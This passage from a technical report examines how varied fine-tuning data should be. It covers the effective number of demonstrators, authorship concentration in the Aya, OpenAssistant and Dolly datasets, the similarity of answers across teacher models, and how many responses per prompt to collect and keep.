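GPT-4o-mini wrote all the stories in every training set, so the variety came from the subject matter and the personas. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "recruit more people". Giving one author 23 different briefs may well be more useful than having 23 authors work from the same brief.

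Another limitation is that every example was a short story, so variety across the dataset was close to variety within a single prompt. In a general instruction dataset, most of the variety in topics comes from the prompts, and adding more subjects may not make the answers more varied when someone asks the same question ten times. The experiment also made all the values on a list equally common, so it is not evidence that a manner with 2% of the data would keep that share in the output.

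### Counting demonstrators

A headcount is a poor measure of how many people a dataset really represents, since a few contributors may have written most of it. A better one is the effective number of demonstrators. If demonstrator $d$ wrote a share $w_d$ of the data, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_d w_d^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two demonstrations drawn at random (with replacement) have the same author. When everyone writes the same amount, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of writers. Suppose one writer has half the data and fifty others have 1% each. The sum is $0.5^2 + 50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.255$, so the effective number is about 3.9, although 51 people took part. The entropy-based effective number that the previous section used for modes would be about 14 here. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the better warning that one writer dominates, because squaring the shares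 puts more weight on the largest one.

Capping each contributor's share sets a minimum for this number. If nobody's share exceeds $c$, then $\sum_d w_d^2 \le c \sum_d w_d = c$, so the effective number is at least $1/c$. A 2% cap therefore guarantees an effective number of at least 50.

If the lopsided dataset has 10,000 items, cutting the main writer from 5,000 items to 100 after collection leaves 51 writers with equal shares but discards almost half the data. Giving each of that writer's items one-fiftieth of the normal weight in the loss also equalizes the shares, and it keeps all the prompts.

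Whether equal shares are appropriate depends on the developer's goal. If the model should reflect a population, each group's share of the data should match its share of that population, and the concentration check should be run within each group. If the developer only wants a range of good approaches, the proportions matter less, and it makes sense to over-recruit people who work in unusual ways.

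The number counts authors, so it can be high even if they all write alike. It should also be calculated separately for each language or type of task, because the overall number can be high even when one person wrote all the demonstrations in one of them.

### The record of the open human-written datasets

A dataset can have many contributors overall but few in each language. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of prompts and responses in 65 languages, with 204,114 items and 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The median language had only 15 contributors, though, and in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi had one writer each, so fine-tuning a model on the Zulu portion teaches it one person's writing style. English had the most contributors (130), and for 95 of them it was a second language.

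The project let contributors write as much as they liked, awarded points for each item, and published a leaderboard. The points and leaderboard probably helped to collect a large dataset from volunteers, but they also rewarded people for writing many items, which concentrates authorship in fewer people.

OpenAssistant is a collection of assistant-style conversations written by more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 69,614 replies in the role of the assistant. According to the paper, a small number of "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the data, which probably over-represents their values and interests. The paper also describes the contributors as 89.1% male with a median age of 26. Those figures seem to come from a survey that 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers,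 answered through the project's chat server, so they are a rough guide at best.

Databricks, a software company, instead asked its own staff to write the demonstrations for Dolly. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries produced about 15,000 prompt-and-response pairs, or three each on average. The average doesn't show whether a few people wrote most of the pairs, and Search Engine Journal reports that the company ran a contest to encourage contributions. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, accepted that the workforce did not fully represent the world's population.

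No Robots, another human-written set, is widely used as part of larger mixtures. The mixture that Springer and colleagues used for their main experiments contained 9,500 prompts from No Robots and 7,132 from a version of OpenAssistant. However varied their writers were, these two sets make up less than 2% of the mixture's 939,344 examples. The listing counts prompts rather than people, so readers can't use it to work out an effective number of demonstrators.

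None of these four collections came with a measurement of how varied a trained model's answers were. Kilcher and colleagues come closest. They trained models on their data but tested them on standard benchmarks, and their evidence on variety is that users "anecdotally" found the output diverse and less robotic than that of commercial models. Singh and colleagues describe contributors, text lengths and reviewers' approval, while the accounts of Dolly describe how the company gathered the data. A simple, useful test would be to train one model on 5,000 OpenAssistant replies from a handful of heavy contributors and another on 5,000 replies to similar prompts from as many people as possible, then compare how much each model's answers to the same prompt vary.

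### What the writers are told

A shared style guide can remove much of the variety gained by recruiting different people. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and safety-aware. When Kilcher and colleagues trained assistants on the data, they saw "a high degree of consistency" between the models' outputs and the guidelines. They meant this as a success, and it is one for safety, but it also suggests that the models learned the shared instructions about tone. The volunteers had another reason to write alike, because a reply earned more points when other users ranked it highly.

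Halfway through the Aya project, the organisers introduced a quality score and asked contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Singh and colleagues report a marked rise in the length of responses afterwards. Editing also made responses 25% longer on average. Longer responses can still vary widely, but the training data will contain fewer of the very short answers that some people would naturally have given.

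One way to limit this is to make rules only about things that should never vary, such as factual accuracy, safety and answering the question, and to leave length, layout, tone and approach to the writer. Example responses should also differ visibly from one another, because contributors who see three examples in bullet points will probably write bullet points.

AI tools are a more serious threat to variety, because many demonstrators can submit answers from the same model. Suppose 100 people each contribute 1% of a dataset, and 40 of them paste in answers from the same chatbot. If we count the chatbot as a single author, the sum of squared shares is $60 \times 0.01^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.166$. The effective number of demonstrators is the reciprocal, about 6, even though the contributor list has 100 names.

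Databricks told its employees not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, which it allowed for some kinds of task, according to a copy of the dataset's description on the data-hosting site DagsHub. Such a rule is hard to enforce. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some of their volunteers may have used automated methods. Schaeffer and colleagues, who dropped their own crowdsourced answers over a similar suspicion, recommend using attention checks and verifying where each text came from. Paying people well to write fewer items each may also help, since someone who has to write 300 answers has more reason to automate the work.

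An anonymous writer identifier is worth storing with every demonstration, whatever the collection rules. Without one, a team can't calculate the effective number of writers, cap or reweight a dominant writer, or hold back all of one person's work to test how well the model fits a writer outside its training data. The identifier can also be used to tell the model whose answer it is imitating. Edits also need to be marked as such. About a third of Aya's items are edited versions of existing text, so they may mix two people's styles, or a person's and a machine translator's.

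### Several teacher models in place of people

Human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use demonstrations written by existing language models instead. Using several models rather than one adds variety only to the extent that their answers differ, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers.

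Researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and selected 100 to study closely. For each request, they drew 50 responses from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9, then compared the responses' embeddings. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Even models from different developers could score high, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reaching 0.81. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen produced the same nine words.

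These similarities need the same caution as the 0.8 threshold in the previous section. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between different ideas, and the least similar pairs of models are at about that level. The highest similarity between models, 0.82, is no lower than the typical similarity among one model's own responses, which exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Adding a second teacher could therefore bring in new ideas or almost none, depending on the pair.

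Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8, whereas it would be 1 if every model had its own style. They treat this as a sign of strong convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. This suggests that the models' responses overlap a good deal but still differ from one model to another.

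The metaphors about time are easier to interpret because they don't depend on embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the responses of 43 of Jiang's models, 90.2% included a comparison of time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a thief, appeared in 4.5%. If a developer collected equal numbers of time metaphors from these models, the effective number of demonstrators would be 43, but about 90% of the responses would compare time to a river. This is an extreme case, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with a newer group of models. People might also favour rivers, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, but neither study has a human baseline to check this.

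Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how much variety pooling adds in the newer group of 15 models. They used effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses' embeddings vary. It averaged 17.4 within one model and 43.7 for all 15 together. Some of that increase comes from sample size, because each model contributed 50 responses, which can vary in at most 49 directions, while the pool had 750.

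Changing the instructions moved the score further. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank rose to 28.9 within a model and 120.2 in the pool, with no change in the number of samples. The new instructions clearly changed the wording, and they made the most common idea less dominant among the responses that a judge could classify. But they probably did not produce many new ideas, since the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance.

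Unlike the work above, *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) tests models trained on the teachers' answers, although it measures accuracy in telecommunications reasoning and not variety. The researchers fine-tuned one model on reasoning from a single teacher and another on a dataset of the same size from several teachers, then gave both 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training | TeleMath: one teacher | TeleMath: several | TeleLogs: one teacher | TeleLogs: several |
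|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.0 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 42.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 75.0 |

According to the report, teacher diversity improved the SFT data, but accuracy right after SFT was lower with several teachers than with one, by 17 points on one test. The advantage appeared only after reinforcement learning. The varied teachers may have given the model more approaches to try, some of them worse on average, and reinforcement learning may then have favored the good ones. But the multi-teacher data also came from generators matched to particular kinds of problem, unlike the single-teacher data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of teachers from the effect of this matching.

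Mixing teacher models is therefore a weak substitute for varied people, particularly when the aim is to reproduce how a population answers. Before relying on it, a developer can compare the models' responses with a small human sample. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) has a suitable design, in which six models receive the same student essays and assignments that human teachers commented on. If the models' responses are much more alike than the people's, adding another similar model is unlikely to help.

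### What uneven writers cost

Recruiting widely brings in people who do the job badly. One Aya contributor misunderstood the task and submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic that did not work as requests, equivalent to nearly 2% of the final dataset. Each prompt was an extract from a text and each response was the next part of it, with no instruction to continue the passage. Capping each contributor at 200 items, or reviewing everyone's first ten, would have limited the damage without making contributors' styles more uniform.

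Some of the variety among competent people is also unhelpful. *SCAR* (2024) contrasts human responses with those of GPT-3.5, which tended to use the same structure, bullet points and transitional phrases. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 offered merge sort or quicksort, while people's answers also included StoogeSort, which is known mainly for being very slow. *SCAR* reports that stylistic features significantly affect how well a fine-tuned model performs, and proposes selecting demonstrations for consistency of style. A developer who does this for efficiency should expect to lose ways of answering along with the noise.

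It is unclear how much using uneven volunteers harms a model. Kilcher and colleagues say that models trained on OpenAssistant data consistently beat their base models on standard language-understanding tests, but the gains were small and one model had none. Falcon-40B rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while Pythia-12B went from 60.33 to 60.28. The uneven volunteers did no obvious harm to what the models knew, but these tests are a poor measure of writing quality.

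The Falcon model that scored 74.0 was trained only on the top-ranked conversations. Another version was trained on OpenAssistant conversations mixed with other instruction datasets. The first scored higher in a chatbot rating (1192 vs. 1053) but lower on a set of OpenAI's tests (0.26 vs. 0.44). The two versions differed in more than the filtering, so these results don't establish whether discarding lower-ranked replies is worthwhile.

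Automatic filtering can also reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, 15 for each of 50 requests, and compared the ratings with scores from language models and from reward models, which predict human preferences. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality and when the raters disagreed. Part of this drop is expected, because any correlation weakens once the clearly good and clearly bad cases are gone. But filtering also does the most damage to variety in these cases, because it discards acceptable answers that some people prefer. A low threshold that removes only broken or wrong responses is safer than keeping the top half, and comparing rejection rates by writer will show whether the filter is removing bad work or one person's way of writing.

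## Keeping several responses to each prompt

A developer who filters for quality often has several candidate responses to each prompt and keeps only the best one. In multi-response training, the developer keeps more of them. The response multiplicity, $K$, is the number of demonstrations kept for each prompt, so a standard dataset has $K = 1$.

One argument for a higher $K$ is that it limits the harm from memorisation. When a prompt has $K$ different responses, the training loss is lowest if each has probability $1/K$, so even a model that memorises its data learns $K$ responses instead of one. Suppose again that 80% of demonstrators answer in prose and 20% in lists, and $K$ of them, chosen at random, answer each prompt. With $K = 2$, both formats appear for 32% of prompts. The share rises to 59% with $K = 4$, 83% with $K = 8$ and 97% with $K = 16$.

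Several responses to a prompt are only a sample of the valid ones. A popular collection of captioned images records five captions for each image, but Chun and Russakovsky cite a re-check that found that, on average, 17.9 of the collection's captions fit each image.

### What extra responses make more precise

Amin and colleagues work out when a higher $K$ is worth having. Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the cross-entropy loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$. With $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the training loss is

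$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_{ij}).$$

The inner average keeps every prompt's weight the same, which matters if some prompts have more responses than others.

This figure is an estimate of the model's loss over all the prompts and responses it might have met. Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure. For a fixed model, the variance of the estimate is

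$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)\big] = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}.$$

$V_x$ is the variance of the expected loss across prompts, and it is large when some prompts have much less predictable answers than others. $V_{y|x}$ is the variance of the loss among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A lower total means training uses a more accurate estimate of the true loss.

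Extra responses shrink only the second term, so the gains level off. Suppose both variances equal 1 and there are 1,000 prompts. The total is 0.002 with one response each, 0.0015 with two, 0.00125 with four and about 0.00106 with sixteen. It can't fall below 0.001, the part due to the choice of prompts. Doubling the number of prompts, with one response each, would bring the total to 0.001 with 2,000 demonstrations. Collecting sixteen responses to each of the original prompts would take 16,000 demonstrations and leave the total slightly higher.

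$V_{y|x}$ is only a rough guide to how many modes the responses contain, because it measures differences in loss rather than meaning. If a model assigns a probability of 50% each to prose and to lists, both formats have the same loss, so the split between them adds nothing to $V_{y|x}$. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the losses are 0.32 and 2.32 bits and the variance is 0.64.

The formula also assumes that the $K$ responses are independent draws from the whole pool of demonstrators. If one person writes all the responses to a prompt, increasing $K$ does not reduce the contribution from differences between people, and the training data for that prompt covers only that person's range of answers. Responses to the same prompt should therefore come from different writers.

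### How many responses to pay for

New prompts reduce both terms, so a developer would always prefer them if they cost the same as extra responses. Let $C_p$ be the cost of a prompt and $C_r$ the cost of a response. A budget $B$ then buys $N = B/(C_p + KC_r)$ prompts with $K$ responses each. Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_x C_p + V_{y|x}C_r + V_x C_r K + \frac{V_{y|x}C_p}{K}\right).$$

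Only the last two terms depend on $K$. One grows with $K$, because money spent on responses is no longer available for prompts, and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

Amin and colleagues estimated the variance ratio, $V_{y|x}/V_x$, for the datasets CodeContests (competitive programming problems), Nectar (dialogues), and Gold and UltraFeedback (both general instructions), using the losses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before further training. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the rule gives $\sqrt{1.102 \times 10} = 3.32$ responses per prompt for CodeContests and $\sqrt{0.122 \times 10} = 1.10$ for Nectar.

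$K$ must be a whole number, so a $K^\star$ slightly above 1 doesn't justify a second response. Two responses beat one only if the variance ratio exceeds $2C_r/C_p$, which is 0.2 at this cost ratio. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio above which two responses beat one.

| Dataset | Variance ratio | $K^\star$ at a cost ratio of 10 | Best whole number | Cost ratio needed for $K = 2$ |
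|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1.102 | 3.32 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Gold | 0.751 | 2.74 | 3 | 2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1 | 14.7 |
| Nectar | 0.122 | 1.10 | 1 | 16.4 |

For CodeContests, three responses per prompt cut the variance by about 23% compared with spending the same money on single responses. Three and four responses differ by less than 1%, but sixteen would be about 20% worse than one because they would leave too little money for prompts.

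These figures depend on responses being cheap, which usually means that a model writes them. A person may take longer to write a good answer than the question took to write. If a response costs as much as a prompt, none of the four datasets passes the test for a second response. A developer who mainly wants variety on each prompt could still reasonably pay for a second response, because the rule only minimises the variance of a loss estimate and does not account for the variety that a memorising model retains.

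To estimate the variance ratio for a new dataset, Amin and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 prompts with 8 to 16 responses each. The developer computes the loss of every response under an existing model, then the mean $\bar{\ell}_i$ and variance $s_i^2$ of the losses for each prompt $i$. With $n$ pilot prompts and $k$ responses to each,

$$\hat{V}_{y|x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2, \qquad \hat{V}_x = \max\left(0,\; \mathrm{Var}(\bar{\ell}_i) - \frac{\hat{V}_{y|x}}{k}\right).$$

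The subtraction is needed because the mean of a few responses is noisy, which makes the prompts look more different from one another than they are. If the average within-prompt variance is 0.40 and the prompt means have a variance of 0.45, then eight responses per prompt give $\hat{V}_x = 0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$. The variance ratio is then 1, and at a cost ratio of 10 the rule gives $K^\star = 3.2$. A ratio estimated from a pilot this small can easily be off by 20% or more, but the rule takes its square root, which roughly halves a moderate percentage error.

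Amin and colleagues tested the budget rule in a simulation where they knew the correct distribution. Each prompt was a list of five numbers, and its valid responses clustered around three equally likely values. Each prompt cost 4 units and each response 1, so the budget of 400 covered between 80 prompts with one response each and 20 prompts with 16 each. The rule predicted that the best $K$ was about 5.3 responses per prompt. The loss on new data was lowest at 6 to 8, which is close to the prediction given how flat the curve is near its minimum.

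### Which responses to keep

Developers who generate responses with a model usually sample more candidates than they need, so they must choose which $K$ to keep. Choosing at random preserves the mix of responses on average, so if 20% of the candidates are lists, an average of 20% of the kept responses will be lists. A higher $K$ only makes the proportions for each prompt more reliable.

Choosing by reward changes what the model is trained to imitate. Suppose four-fifths of the demonstrators write prose and the rest write lists, but a reward model scores every list slightly above every prose answer. If the developer keeps only the top response to each prompt, that response is a list whenever the candidates include one. This happens for 59% of prompts with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. Cross-entropy training then teaches the model to reproduce the filtered data, so it mostly writes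 lists.

As the example suggests, a larger pool makes the problem worse. Amin and colleagues prove that if one mode dominates the very highest scores, the average training update converges to the update for that mode alone as the pool grows. That mode need not have the best average score, since a mode of uneven quality can supply most of the top responses and displace one that is reliably good.

Another option is to pick responses that differ. Amin and colleagues' method, GRADES, gives a set of kept responses $S$ the score

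$$F(S) = \sum_{i} q_i^{\alpha}\,\max_{j \in S}\left(q_j^{\alpha}\, s_{ij}\right),$$

where $i$ runs over all the candidates, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q_i$ is a quality score rescaled to be positive. When $\alpha = 0$, quality drops out, and the score is high if every candidate has a close relative among the kept responses. Raising $\alpha$ puts more weight on quality. The algorithm starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whichever response raises $F$ most, until it has $K$. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible $F$, but that is a guarantee about the score and not about the trained model.

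Selecting for difference also distorts the proportions. If the similarity measure separates prose from lists cleanly and $K = 2$, GRADES with $\alpha = 0$ keeps one of each for every prompt whose pool contains both, which moves the training data towards 50/50. That suits a developer who wants a range of approaches, but it is a mistake for one who wants to reproduce the demonstrators' proportions. The second developer would ideally label the candidates by mode and keep them in proportion, such as four prose answers and one list when $K = 5$. This removes random variation from sampling without changing the target proportions. However, it requires reliable labels, and sentence embeddings are a poor substitute in mathematics or code, where two solutions can look different but use the same algorithm.

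The researchers compared the selection rules by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Gold, which has 64 candidates per prompt, and sampling 16 responses to each test prompt. They measured coverage as the average similarity between a held-out response and the closest of the 16 samples, diversity as the average embedding distance among the samples, and reward as the highest score any sample received.

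| Kept for each prompt | Reference loss | Reward | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at random | 1.556 | 10.63 | 0.786 | 0.301 |
| 1 with the highest reward | 1.602 | 13.04 | 0.776 | 0.259 |
| 16 at random | 1.441 | 8.30 | 0.803 | 0.287 |
| 16 with the highest reward | 1.483 | 11.15 | 0.796 | 0.240 |
| 16 most diverse | 1.446 | 8.43 | 0.805 | 0.333 |
| 16 by quality and diversity | 1.449 | 9.28 | 0.807 | 0.286 |

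As the theory predicts, selecting responses by reward gave the highest rewards and the least varied output at both settings. Keeping sixteen high-reward responses still fitted the held-out data better than keeping one random response, so a larger $K$ partly made up for the biased selection.

### A better fit without more variety

Training on sixteen random responses per prompt instead of one lowered the reference loss substantially, but diversity fell slightly, from 0.301 to 0.287. On CodeContests, diversity barely changed, at 0.326 with one random response, 0.323 with two and 0.330 with four. On Gold, diversity rose visibly only when the responses were selected to differ from one another, and only at $K = 8$ and above. With $K = 2$, the selected responses gave a diversity of 0.272, lower than with a single random response.

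The drop in diversity isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that was too diffuse can become less diverse as it fits its demonstrators better. Judging whether 0.287 is closer to the right value than 0.301 would require the same diversity score for the held-out responses.

The reward more likely fell, from 10.63 to 8.30, because small open models wrote Gold's responses, and a model that imitates them better is probably a worse assistant. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the dataset. The method is limited in general because extra responses give a more precise picture only of whoever wrote them. If a chatbot that writes prose 97% of the time supplies all the candidates, keeping sixteen of them will teach the model that 97/3 split accurately, even if the human population it should reflect is split 80/20.

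The improvement in fit itself is consistent. Going from one random response to two lowered the reference loss on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Loss, $K = 1$ | Loss, $K = 2$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 800 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold | 800 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 1,600 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar | 1,200 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

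Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the Gold result means the model gave each held-out token about 4% more probability on average, and the CodeContests result means about 8% more.

Amin and colleagues point out that the two datasets with high variance ratios gained most, as their theory predicts. But four datasets are limited evidence, and the two with lower ratios are in the wrong order. CodeContests and Gold also had the fewest training prompts, so they may have gained more because they had less data. The comparison also doesn't test the budget rule, because the number of prompts stayed the same when $K$ doubled, whereas under a fixed budget it would have fallen. Nectar could therefore gain 1.8% from a second response even though, under the rule, one isn't worth buying at a cost ratio of 10.

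On Gold, the researchers also raised $K$ from 1 to 16 for seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The loss fell at every step for every model, with total reductions ranging from 0.071 for Qwen-3.5-4B to 0.160 for Gemma-4-E2B. Instruction tuning may have removed much of the models' variety before the experiment began. As a check, the researchers also tested the Llama-3.1-8B base model, whose loss fell by 5.6%, compared with 7.4% for the instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the better fit doesn't depend on earlier tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the base model's variety survived.

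The gains also level off more slowly than the variance formula suggests. Each doubling of $K$ halves the part of the variance that depends on responses, so each improvement should be about half the previous one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the successive improvements were 0.041, 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021. An exact match would be surprising, since the formula describes the precision of a loss estimate, not the final loss, but something else is probably contributing to the gains too.

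Repetition is a plausible explanation. The researchers gave every run the same number of training steps, so the model with $K = 1$ trained on each response sixteen times as often as the model with $K = 16$. They call this conservative because the larger dataset got no extra training. But repetition encourages memorisation, which raises the loss on held-out responses, so the design may have put the single-response runs at a disadvantage. A fairer test would add a third run with as many different demonstrations as the $K = 16$ run but only one for each prompt, which none of the language-model comparisons includes.

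The closest experiment is on paraphrases. Amin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,000 items, each with four versions of a request and four responses to each version. They trained on one version with one response, one version with four responses, or four versions with one response each, where the four responses were either distinct or near-duplicates.

| Training data for each item | Pairs | Reference loss | Coverage |
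|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one response | 1 | 1.691 | 0.707 |
| One version, four responses | 4 | 1.622 | 0.713 |
| Four versions, distinct responses | 4 | 1.616 | 0.712 |
| Four versions, similar responses | 4 | 1.630 | 0.714 |
| Four versions, four responses each | 16 | 1.566 | 0.715 |

Four paraphrases with distinct responses did as well as four responses to a single version, which supports the claim that a repetitive dataset already contains, in effect, several responses to some prompts. The researchers also say that near-duplicate responses helped substantially less, but the figures don't really support this. Near-duplicates lowered the loss by 0.061 and distinct responses by 0.075, so near-duplicates gave about four-fifths of the benefit. Coverage rose only from 0.707 to 0.713 with four distinct responses, and to 0.714 with near-duplicates. Most of the gain seems to have come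 from training on more text.

It is also debatable how much the distinct responses differed. For a request about a baker who hides encouraging notes in fortune cookies, the four stories give the baker different names (Mei, Anh, David and Yuki), but in each one the baker writes the notes personally and customers keep coming in. NoveltyBench counts stories with the same plot and different names as one answer, so it might well group several of these together.

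An extra response can be a deliberate paraphrase. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method that pairs each prompt with several answers that say the same thing in different words. A model generates each new answer after seeing the earlier ones, and an automatic check confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. Such data may make a model's phrasing more varied, but by design they contain no new modes.

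CodeContests can test whether a better fit leads to better answers, because a computer can run the programs. With two random responses per problem instead of one, pass@16 rose from 14% to 17%, while the share of single attempts that succeeded stayed at about 4%. Pass@16 was 13% with four random responses and 19%, the best result, with the two highest-reward responses. The test set has only 100 problems, so each of these differences is only a few problems and could easily be due to chance.

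### Several solutions to one mathematics problem

Mathematics is well suited to testing this method because a problem can have several correct solutions and a computer can check the final answers. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 300 worked solutions from a public dataset with 16 solutions per problem. One version used one solution for each of 300 problems, and another used three solutions for each of 100 problems.

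Many solutions to a problem can all use the same method. The researchers used a judge model to examine 1,600 problems, each with at least ten usable solutions, and found that for 58% of them every solution followed essentially the same strategy. They therefore needed a way to find problems that had been solved with different strategies.

Their measure begins by having a language model summarise each solution as three to five steps. An embedding model turns every step into a vector. If the shorter solution has steps $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_m$ and the longer one has steps $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_n$, the divergence between them is

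$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)\right).$$

The divergence measure compares each step of the shorter solution with its closest match in the longer one, so a pair scores low if one solution only spells out the other in more detail. According to a judge model, in a test on 100 problems, the pair with the highest divergence used different strategies 53% of the time, compared with 40% for pairs chosen by embedding the whole text and 27% for random pairs. In the other 47% of problems, the measure either picked the wrong pair or had no pair with different strategies to pick.

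Ju and colleagues used the measure to choose both the problems and the three solutions to each. Before training, the model scored 46.1% at pass@1 and 75.0% at pass@16 on the hardest level of MATH500, a standard set of competition problems.

| Problems | Solutions to each | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 1 random | 49.3 | 77.4 |
| 100 random | 3 random | 49.1 | 77.2 |
| 100 random | 3 divergent | 50.9 | 77.4 |
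| 100 with divergent solutions | 3 random | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| 100 with divergent solutions | 3 divergent | 52.6 | 79.3 |

Training on three random solutions to each problem worked no better than training on one. Choosing divergent solutions to random problems did not change pass@16. Choosing only the problems helped a little, and choosing both helped most. Across three sets of test problems, the full method raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points over single solutions, with little change in pass@1. The largest gain was 4.99 points on AIME24, or about one and a half of the competition's 30 problems.

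The single-solution run used random problems and the full method used selected ones, so the comparison also reflects the choice of problems. Problems that can be solved in several ways may be better training material. A run with one solution to each selected problem would have shown how much the extra solutions contribute.

The effect on variety was small. On test problems that the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average divergence among its correct solutions rose from 15.2 with single-solution training to 15.8 with the full method. On easier problems it fell from 13.3 to 12.6. Ju and colleagues see this as a useful adjustment, in which the model explores more on harder problems. The changes could also be noise. Ju and colleagues also used the same divergence score to select the training data.

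With the total fixed at 300 solutions, pass@16 peaked at three per problem and was slightly lower with four or five. This is consistent with the budget rule, since adding solutions per problem meant using fewer problems. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that the number of solutions per problem made even less difference with only 50 examples. Performance was about the same with ten problems and five solutions each, 25 problems with two each, and 50 problems with one each.

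Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, ran a cleaner test of whether distinct solutions matter. They had several leading models produce at least ten correct solutions to each question, then built one training set from the most divergent solutions and another from the least divergent. Both sets had the same questions and the same number of solutions. For one of their three tasks, finding a path through a grid with blocked points, each set had four solutions to each of 250 questions. The table gives the average over four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

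| Task | pass@1 (%), similar → divergent | pass@10 (%), similar → divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 25.6 → 25.4 | 36.8 → 45.3 |
| Math-500 | 34.0 → 35.4 | 54.5 → 61.9 |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 42.5 → 43.2 | 59.0 → 61.8 |

Across all the tasks, divergent solutions raised pass@10 by 6.2 points and pass@1 by 0.65. The much larger gain over ten attempts suggests that the model tried more approaches. On the mazes, three of the four models became slightly less accurate on a single attempt. Some of the benefit could come from mixing the styles of different teacher models, since the divergent sets may have drawn on several teachers and the similar sets mainly on one.

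Li and colleagues also tested whether a higher temperature could match the effect of training on divergent solutions, using their two smallest models. For Llama-3.2-1B on Math-500, training on similar solutions and then raising the temperature to 1.2 gave a pass@10 of 42.1%, compared with 48.6% from divergent solutions at the default temperature. Pass@1 was also lower. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mazes, the two approaches were nearly equal, with 27.0% pass@1 and 42.8% pass@10 from the higher temperature and 26.5% and 43.6% from divergent solutions. On the Python problems, the higher temperature gave the better pass@10 for both models but lowered pass@1 by 6 to 8 points.

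## Telling the model whose answer it is imitating

Pooled training treats the differences between writers as chance, even when the dataset has several responses to every prompt. A developer who stored a writer identifier with each demonstration can instead tell the model who is answering. The developer puts a conditioning tag before each response and trains the model to predict only the response. The tag is text or a special token that shows which writer to imitate, such as an identity code ("writer 72"), a persona description ("a retired nurse who prefers short answers") or a few of the writer's earlier answers. Once the model is in use, each request needs a tag, which a person can choose or a program can draw at random.

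### Variation between writers and within them

A tagged model learns a separate distribution $p(y \mid x, d)$ for each demonstrator $d$. Drawing a tag and then sampling a response gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d),$$

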